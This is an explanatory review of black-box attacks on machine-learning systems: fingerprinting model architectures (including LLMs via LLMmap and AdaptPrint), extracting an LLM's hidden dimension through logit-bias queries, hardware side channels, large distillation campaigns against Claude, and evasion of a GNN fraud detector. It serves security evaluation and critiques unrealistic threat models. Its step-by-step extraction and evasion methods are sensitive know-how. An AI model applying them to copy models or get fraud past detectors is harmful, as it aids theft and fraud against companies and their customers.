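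1. **Decision trees.** Change one feature slightly and query again. A tree's score stays exactly the same unless the change crosses one of its thresholds, so repeated identical scores suggest a tree.
2. **Kernel models.** Make one feature enormous, then disturb it further. With a Gaussian kernel, which measures how close an input is to stored examples, the score barely moves.
3. **Linear models.** Collect enough answers to solve for every weight. With n features and C classes, this takes Cn + C queries. If the equations have a consistent solution, the model is linear.
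4. **Neural networks.** Train a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent surrogate, and design adversarial inputs on each. The surrogate whose inputs fool the victim most often indicates the type.

The last test works much like SASS, which also identifies a victim by seeing which attacks succeed. The kernel test could mistake a neural network with tanh activations for a kernel model, since the network's output may also level off at extreme inputs. Ma, Yang and colleagues demonstrate the system but don't report how often it is right. The system relies on confidence scores, and the tree test in particular would fail with hard labels, because a small change to one feature rarely changes any model's label.

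Sniffer does not cover GNNs, and a literature search found no method that identifies a GNN's architecture from queries alone. But the formulas for the common architectures suggest that an attacker could use scores to tell them apart. The attacker would need to submit small graphs of their own design and compare the scores for one account. In the first two rows of the table, all accounts have identical features.

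| Comparison | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE (mean) | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, all linked to one another, against six | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Six accounts, all linked to one another, against one account linked to five others | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| An account with two neighbours of a different kind, against six | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |

In the first row, only GIN's score changes, because its sum grows with each neighbour. The GCN's score changes in the second row because Kipf and Welling's normalisation produces a true average only when every account has the same number of links. In the third row, extra neighbours reduce the weight of a GAT node's own features, but GraphSAGE stores those features separately and its neighbour mean stays the same.

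Five queries would be enough for all three comparisons. An attacker might need a few more to infer the depth, by changing accounts at increasing distances from the target until the score no longer changed.

This method is derived from textbook formulas, and it could fail against a real detector that mixes architectures or uses the number of payments as a feature. Hard labels would also hide most of the differences, since a change in score changes the label only if the score crosses the decision boundary. The attacker would first have to use queries to find an account close to that boundary.

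### From a family to a layout and exact weights

Learning that a victim is a ResNet or a GCN leaves its number of layers and units unknown. For ordinary ReLU networks, exact scores can reveal these too. Consider a network with one input and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

The slope of the victim's output is 0 for inputs below 1, 1 between 1 and 3, and −1 above 3. An attacker can infer from the two kinks that at least two hidden units switch on, and at which inputs. The changes in slope show how strongly each unit affects the output.

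Rolnick and Kording extended this idea to deep networks in 2020 and recovered the arrangement of the units as well as their weights. In the input space, a first-layer unit switches on along a flat boundary, while a deeper unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's. These bends show which units come first. The method needs precise scores because hard labels don't reveal kinks in the network's output away from the decision boundary.

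Many attacks that recover exact weights assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, assume that the attacker knows exactly how many units the network has, how they are connected and which activation functions they use. They train a population of surrogates with this architecture and search for inputs on which the surrogates disagree most, since the victim's answers to those inputs rule out the most candidates. When they compare the recovered weights with the victim's, they ignore differences that don't change the outputs, such as the order of the hidden units.

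Reconstructing a small digit classifier with about 102,000 parameters took between 550,000 and 3.3 million queries in different experiments, or roughly five to 32 per parameter. The largest reconstruction had 1.6 million parameters and took 5.5 million queries. The recovered weights were almost exact, and the copies always gave the same classifications as the victims.

Goldfeder and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that many companies publish their architectures and that hardware can leak the rest. But their attack cannot help an attacker who lacks this information, and it needs far more queries than a fraudster could send unnoticed.

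### Naming a language model

Identification is easier for language models, because many services run one of a few dozen well-known models behind their own interface. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from at most eight prompts. Their method, much like that of Oh and colleagues, uses a trained classifier to compare the answers. They tested it with different sampling settings and system prompts (the hidden instructions that a service adds to each request), but only on simulated applications.

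A prompt is useful for identifying a model if different models answer it differently but the same model answers it similarly under different settings. Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini, made by Microsoft, called itself GPT-4, and that a Qwen model named DeepMind as its maker. False answers can still help because they often differ between versions.

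Identifying the victim's model with eight queries can save an attacker thousands of later ones. If the model is open, the attacker learns its architecture and can download its weights to design the attack locally. If it is proprietary, the architecture and weights stay hidden, but the attacker can buy access from the developer and use the model as a nearly perfect surrogate, which avoids the application's query limit and monitoring.

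Later work has improved the choice of prompts. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to select them. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, argue that any fixed set of prompts works poorly in practice, because long system prompts change the answers and safety filters block unusual questions. They instead send questions that suit the service, such as a medical question for a medical assistant. They then find the candidate model whose responses are most consistent with the service's, on the original question and on continuations and follow-up questions built from the service's answer.

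With 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, compared with about 48% for the baseline. The right model was among its top five candidates 92.1% of the time. An attacker could prepare an attack for each of those five.

Modified models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace 22 models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in five cases and among the top three in eleven. This task differs from recognising a known version, but it resembles the one facing an attacker whose victim has retrained a public model on private data.

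An attacker who can repeat a question can sometimes infer the victim's model family from very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) presents a method that repeatedly asks for a single token, a word or part of one, and records how often each answer appears. Among 165 models on the commercial platform OpenRouter, the method identified the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It could not distinguish one model sold under a proprietary brand from an open Qwen model.

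Repeating a query works here because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the frequencies of the words across answers approximate the hidden probabilities. A fraud detector normally gives the same account the same label every time, so a fraudster would learn nothing more by repeating the query.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls a method active if the investigator chooses the queries, as in all the methods above, and passive if it relies on answers to other people's queries. One study it cites used the actions and timings recorded by a website to identify which of 14 models was running a browsing agent. A query limit offers no protection against passive identification.

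### Measuring a language model's width

An unfamiliar model's outputs may still reveal some of its dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that the kink-finding attacks do not scale to production language models, partly because the inputs are discrete tokens and the activations are often not ReLU. They targeted the last layer instead.

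A language model turns a prompt p into a vector g(p) with h entries, its hidden dimension. It then computes a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W g(p)

W has l rows and h columns, and l is much larger than h. The logit vectors therefore span at most h dimensions, however many prompts the attacker sends. If h were 2, the vectors for any three prompts would lie in one plane, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

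The attacker collects logits for more than h prompts, where h is the model's hidden dimension, arranges them in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. Without rounding errors, every value after the largest h would be zero. In practice these values are slightly above zero, so the attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest and estimates h by counting those before the sharpest relative drop. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the estimate was 2,047.

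Commercial services did not return all the logits, but OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then compare them with a reference token and subtract the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered every logit up to a shared constant.

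The attack found the exact hidden dimension of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. It cost about $1 for the smallest model, ada, which has a hidden dimension of 1,024, and $200 to $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered W, up to an unknown linear transformation. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

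The same algebra reveals little about the fraud detector, because the attack requires more outputs than hidden units and the detector has only two classes. The attack could work on a GNN with many classes. The default GCN of Zhao and colleagues has 16 hidden units and 40 classes on OGBN-Arxiv, so full, precise scores for a few dozen nodes should reveal a width of about 16.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, studied what an attacker can still infer now that most commercial providers have removed the bias option and show the log-probability of only the token the model produces. Their attack, NightVision, sends strange strings of characters that make the next token very unpredictable. It repeats each prompt until a large set of prompts have produced many of the same tokens, then builds a matrix from those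 tokens' log-probabilities and analyses it in a similar way.

On 32 open models, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. To estimate the number of layers L, the attack measures how long the model takes to start answering prompts of different lengths:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

Here T is the time, ℓ the prompt's length and d the hidden dimension. The attacker fits β and α on open models. For models with more than three billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, even when the attacker knew the hidden dimension.

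The median number of tokens used was about 400 billion per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and the resulting figure is often wrong by a fifth or more. Removing the bias option has therefore replaced a cheap, exact measurement with an expensive, approximate one. Ellis and colleagues tested only open models, and they warn that the timing estimates depend on the victim's hardware and software.

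An attacker can roughly estimate the size of the victim model from its text output alone. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model predicts the next word of famous texts, such as religious works and classic novels. A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise, so these measurements give a lower bound on its number of parameters. They do not show how the parameters are arranged.

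### Hardware leaks and published designs

An attacker who can run programs on the victim's machine may learn the model's architecture without relying on the model's answers. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) uses the fact that a neural network spends much of its time multiplying matrices in blocks. The architecture determines the number of multiplications and the size of the matrices, and both leave traces in the processor's shared cache, a small, fast memory. On VGG and ResNet models, these traces greatly reduced the number of possible architectures. *InferNet* (2023) uses summary statistics of a graphics processor's activity to choose among a larger set of candidates.

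Similar leaks affect GNNs, although the example closest to the fraud case exposes data rather than the architecture. *SLAC* (2026) describes an attack on a GCN running on an Apple chip. The attacker observed which feature vectors the graphics processor read and typically recovered over 94% of a node's edges. A shop that reaches the fraud detector through the internet cannot observe the cache. It can measure response times, but network delays would make the measurements less precise.

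An attacker can sometimes learn the architecture from public papers, model cards, engineering blogs or job advertisements, without using any queries. The company in the running example publishes nothing, so the fraudster would have to rely on what similar firms disclose. The paper on *Grad*, the detector that WeChat Pay tested, is a better guide to what a payment company might use than the popularity of GCNs in research, but this company may have built something else.

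## What black-box evaluations show about deployed systems

The fraudster may never learn how the payment company built its detector. Researchers still often conclude from black-box experiments that systems of this kind are at risk. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The attack succeeds against the victims in the experiment.
2. Deployed victims resemble the ones in the experiment.
3. Real attackers have the data, access and query budget that the experiment assumes.

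An experiment directly tests only whether the attack succeeds against the victim models used in that experiment. Ngo and colleagues showed that even this result depends on choices such as which nodes to attack. Evidence for the other two premises must come from outside the experiment.

### Would a deployed graph model be a GCN?

Few companies describe their graph models in detail. One of the best-known exceptions is PinSage, a recommendation system that Pinterest engineers and Stanford researchers described in 2018. It works on a graph of about three billion nodes, which represent images and the boards where users collect them.

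PinSage's designers call it a graph convolutional network, but its layers differ from those in Kipf and Welling's GCN. PinSage takes short random walks from each image, keeps the nodes visited most often, and gives more weight to those with more visits. It then concatenates the neighbours' combined vectors with the image's own vector, as GraphSAGE does. An attacker who trained a standard GCN based on the designers' label would have a surrogate that doesn't match PinSage's architecture.

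Scale is another reason to doubt that a large system uses a plain GCN. Kipf and Welling's original training procedure processes the entire graph at every step, which is impractical with billions of nodes, whereas sampling neighbours keeps the computation per step manageable. PinSage also returns recommended images instead of a class, so an attack that needs class labels or scores would have to be redesigned for it.

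One system is not enough to estimate how common GCNs are in industry, and companies that publish their designs may be unusual. But on OGBN-Arxiv, a GCN was the best surrogate only if the attacker was at least 70% sure the victim was a GCN. An attacker targeting a private fraud detector on a heterophilous graph would probably have little basis for that much confidence.

### Defended and undefended victims

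Deployed models may also differ from experimental ones in how they were trained. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often three of the strongest attacks changed the victim's prediction.

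| Attack | How it works | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Designs images on variants of one surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| BASES | Uses queries to reweight ten surrogates | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Uses queries to search with a generator trained on four surrogates | 89.6% | 3.6% |

The defended and ordinary models had the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training. The most successful attack on the defended model was the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, and it succeeded only 16% of the time. Even with four times the query budget, BASES and TREMBA were far less successful against the defended model than against the ordinary one.

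Djilani and colleagues then attacked four larger models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, that share a stronger form of adversarial training. The Square Attack succeeded between 8.6% and 8.9% of the time against each model, and the surrogate-based attacks stayed below 2%. Differences between architectures would be hard to see at such low rates, so the similar results are weaker evidence against an effect of architecture than they may seem.

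BASES succeeded against Swin-L, a defended transformer, 1.3% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% of the time with adversarially trained ones. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered its success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. Defended models' gradients were also more similar to each other than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures. An attacker on image models may therefore gain more from learning whether the victim was adversarially trained than from learning its architecture.

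Deployed systems may still be unsafe. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that security practitioners have not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. If so, the undefended model may be the more realistic victim. An evaluation that covers only defended or only undefended models could be wrong about the other kind by more than 80 percentage points.

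### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About a third (32.8%) said that outsiders could query their model and see its outputs but could not access its training data or weights. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to anything. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6% of respondents' systems, and white-box evasion for 4.1%.

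The next table compares the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that published attacks need. The paper counts come from earlier surveys of the research. About 19% of respondents did not answer this question.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
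| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Most research effort has gone into attacks that need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but few real systems have limits in that range. An attack that needs 100,000 queries fits the limits of about 17% of respondents' systems, and one that needs only 100 fits about 29%, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency brings only 12 percentage points more systems within reach. Getting below 100 queries could add up to another 15.5 points, which makes Podhajski and colleagues' experiments with 100 and ten labels more relevant to practice than they might seem.

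The survey doesn't measure other benefits of efficiency, such as a lower price and less risk of detection. Its figures are self-reported and don't show how many respondents used GNNs. Fewer than 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance.

Access to data is a bigger problem for the graph literature, because many attacks designed on a substitute GCN start from the victim's full graph and training labels. Only 6.6% of respondents said their training data was public, while 71.6% said outsiders could not reach it. This assumption of full access holds for Cora, which is a public citation graph, but a payment company would have little reason to release its records.

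*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query. The paper cites an argument that the most practical attacks on these systems are blind changes to network traffic, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Even an attack limited to 50 queries requires access that outsiders do not have to such a system.

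### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also examined a commercial detector of phishing websites that uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

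This evidence is incomplete because incident databases omit attacks that nobody noticed. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss a very good evasion attack, which the detector would classify as legitimate with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

An attacker could also run an automated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure as a gradient-based attack, but would pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. This kind of attacker is worth taking seriously because the naive baseline of Ngo and colleagues sometimes beat gradient-based attacks on graphs.

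Human expertise can replace queries too. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. By query count alone, the winning team was the more efficient attacker, but the extra time it took may have outweighed the 288 queries it saved.

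A real attacker usually has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so an attacker may not be able to tell which change worked. WeChat Pay's system has a similar structure.

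If a fraudster has a 60% chance of fooling the graph model, a 50% chance of passing the fixed rules and a 50% chance of getting past a human reviewer, and these chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds 15% of the time. Testing the graph model alone would give a success rate of 60%. These numbers are invented, and the chances may not be independent. The attack could succeed less often if fake payments that fool the model look absurd to a reviewer, or more often if accounts that the model passes never reach a reviewer.

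### Copying language models on a large scale

The evidence for extraction attacks is much stronger, at least for language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of violating its terms by training their own models on the answers of its Claude models, a practice called distillation. Below, an "exchange" means a prompt and its reply.

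| Company | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

In total, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. Later exchange counts are larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 a day per account.

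A daily limit of 1,000 queries per account would not have stopped this campaign. If an attacker can open accounts in bulk, their total query budget depends on how many accounts escape detection. The fraud-screening company has the same problem if a fraudster can register as several shops.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make a similar accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, which names six companies and describes billions of tokens extracted over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the earlier campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. These accounts come from the targets and the US government, which have commercial and political interests in the matter.

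The alleged copiers did not need to know Claude's architecture. They wanted capabilities such as coding and reasoning, which require accuracy rather than fidelity to Claude's outputs, so they could train a model of their own design on its answers. Each answer was also a long text, which carries far more information than a one-bit label such as "fraud" or "legitimate".

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. The official interface shows only the final answer, so a threat model based on it would have underestimated what this attacker could obtain.

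The companies have responded by detecting suspicious patterns and making answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers, which avoids the problem with random wrong labels that also reach honest customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%, though Anthropic can only count the copying it detects or estimates.

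These campaigns show that someone will pay for black-box extraction on a huge scale when the victim is valuable enough. But they are poor evidence about query-limited attacks on GNNs, because the attackers had millions of queries and a different goal.

### Why grant the attacker the architecture?

The evidence so far suggests that many graph experiments assume the attacker knows too much about the victim model. Security researchers still have good reasons to assume a well-informed attacker. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. By this principle, a company should assume that the fraudster knows its detector is, say, a two-layer GraphSAGE model.

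The weights are the closest thing a neural network has to a secret key, but a company can't replace them as easily as a cipher's user can replace a key. Retraining on the same data would give new weights but much the same decision boundary, which is one reason attacks transfer between models. Secret weights therefore protect a classifier less than a secret key protects a cipher, and a secret architecture protects it even less. If a fraudster has narrowed a detector down to GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN, learning which one it is takes only two bits of information. The fraudster could also design one attack to work against all four.

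Architectures also leak through papers, hardware and former employees. Many companies don't build their own. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents used third-party models and retrained them on their own data, so an attacker might recognise the public component.

The strongest experimental argument comes from attacks adapted to a particular defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences for GNNs and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. Researchers had usually tested such defences with edge changes designed on an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared those changes with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture, weights, data and defence.

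One defence, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between nodes with very different features, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. The adaptive attack considers only edges that the filter would keep. A first version of this attack took about half an hour to develop.

SVD-GCN took about three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix A with a simplified version, LRA(A), which keeps only the graph's main patterns and discards most of the edges that an ordinary attack adds. LRA stands for low-rank approximation. This step also makes the gradients unstable, so the attacker replaces it during the search. If δA is the attacker's change to the graph, the attacker uses

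LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ Weight(A)

Here ∘ means multiplying matching entries, and Weight(A) is larger for edges that fit the graph's main patterns. The gradients then point towards edges that the simplification will keep. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

Across the defences, the adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, on a measure that combines results for many perturbation budgets. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to resist the adaptive attacks better, so careless settings don't explain the failures.

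The 40% reflects more than knowledge of the architecture, since the adaptive attacker also has the weights and knows how the defence works. Isolating the effect of knowing the architecture would require a third attacker, who trains a surrogate with the victim's architecture and defence but learns the weights independently. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred attacks between defences, the adaptive attack was the most effective in 15 of 16 cases, but many defences were also vulnerable to an attack designed for another defence. Attacks designed against ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph during training, transferred especially well. An attacker who doesn't know the victim may therefore do better with a well-chosen defended surrogate than with a plain GCN.

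*GPromptShield* (2026) also argues that defences fail when they depend on a hand-picked property, because an attacker can deliberately preserve it. It describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on attack-generated edges and delete whatever looks foreign to the original graph. This removes the need to choose a property, but the detector still learns from particular attacks, and an adaptive attacker could try to evade it too.

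### Worst-case robustness and likely harm

Critics of these tests object that a claim of practical danger needs a plausible attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The photograph of skiers that Google Cloud Vision labelled "dog" fits the second description, because it showed that the attack works on a commercial model without identifying anyone who would benefit.

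Both sides can be right, because they are estimating different quantities. Let S(a) be the success rate of an attack a. A worst-case test estimates

max S(a), over all attacks a that the threat model allows

Likely harm also depends on P(a), how often anyone tries the attack, and on L(a), the loss when it succeeds:

Σ P(a) S(a) L(a), over everything attackers actually do

Suppose a white-box attack on the fraud detector's edges succeeds 90% of the time, but only one fraud attempt in 100,000 uses it. Buying a stolen account with a clean history works 30% of the time, and one attempt in ten does this. If each success causes the same loss, stolen accounts cause more than 3,000 times as much expected harm. The worst-case test would miss them if its threat model covers only added and deleted edges.

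A worst-case result is therefore more informative when the model passes than when it fails. If no white-box attack within a given perturbation budget can fool the detector, no black-box attack within that budget can either, whatever surrogate the fraudster chooses. A failure shows only that a harmful change exists, and a fraudster with hard labels and 100 queries may never find it. A pass based on experiments is still provisional, because a stronger attack may be found later, as happened with the graph defences.

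In the image experiments, white-box and black-box tests sometimes ranked models differently. One of the nine defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong, mainly white-box attacks. Yet several black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older and simpler defences, probably because these attacks used ordinary surrogate models that resembled its ordinary half. Overall, though, models that resisted AutoAttack better also resisted black-box attacks better.

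Training a model to withstand unrealistic attacks doesn't always protect it from realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks that can produce impossible inputs with attacks that follow the rules of the domain, such as the rule that an altered malicious program must still work. Training on the unrealistic inputs protected detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from realistic attacks, but it helped text classifiers only a little and malware detectors not at all.

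The unrealistic attacks helped when they changed inputs in the same directions as the realistic ones, and by similar amounts. They are tempting because they are much faster. For malware, the realistic attack took 45 seconds per example, more than 22,000 times as long as the unrealistic one. A fraud detector trained to resist arbitrary changes to account features could have the same weakness as the malware detectors if fraudsters can change only a few features, and only in certain combinations.

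### What a report should state

Readers can judge how far a result applies to a deployed system only if the paper gives enough detail about the attacker and the victims. The table lists five such details, with an example of each for an extraction attack on a fraud detector.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of the query budget | 1,000 accounts, submitted one at a time, each with its direct payments from the last 30 days |
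| Type of answer | Hard label, returned before the next query |
| Overlap with the victim's data | No shared accounts, and payments from a different company |
| How the attacker chose the surrogate | Trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model on 700 answers and kept the one that best predicted the other 300 |
| Results for every victim–surrogate pair | Fidelity of all three surrogates for each of five victims, including a defended GNN and a set of decision trees |

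Evaluators should report the surrogate's hyperparameters and where they came from, because tuning the surrogate and victim over the same grid can unintentionally make them alike. They should also report whether the attacker could have chosen the surrogate without seeing the victim's results. If the attacker tests three surrogates on the victim and picks the best, the queries used in those tests should count toward the query budget.

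Queries are only part of what an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. A fraudster may prefer an attack that needs 10,000 queries and no expertise to one that needs 100 queries and three days of an expert's time.

Results for every surrogate-victim pair are more useful than an average because different readers need different results. The company knows which model it runs and can look up how well each surrogate works against it. An outsider who doesn't know the model can weight the victims by how likely each one seems, and can see how much the estimate changes if the victim isn't a GCN.
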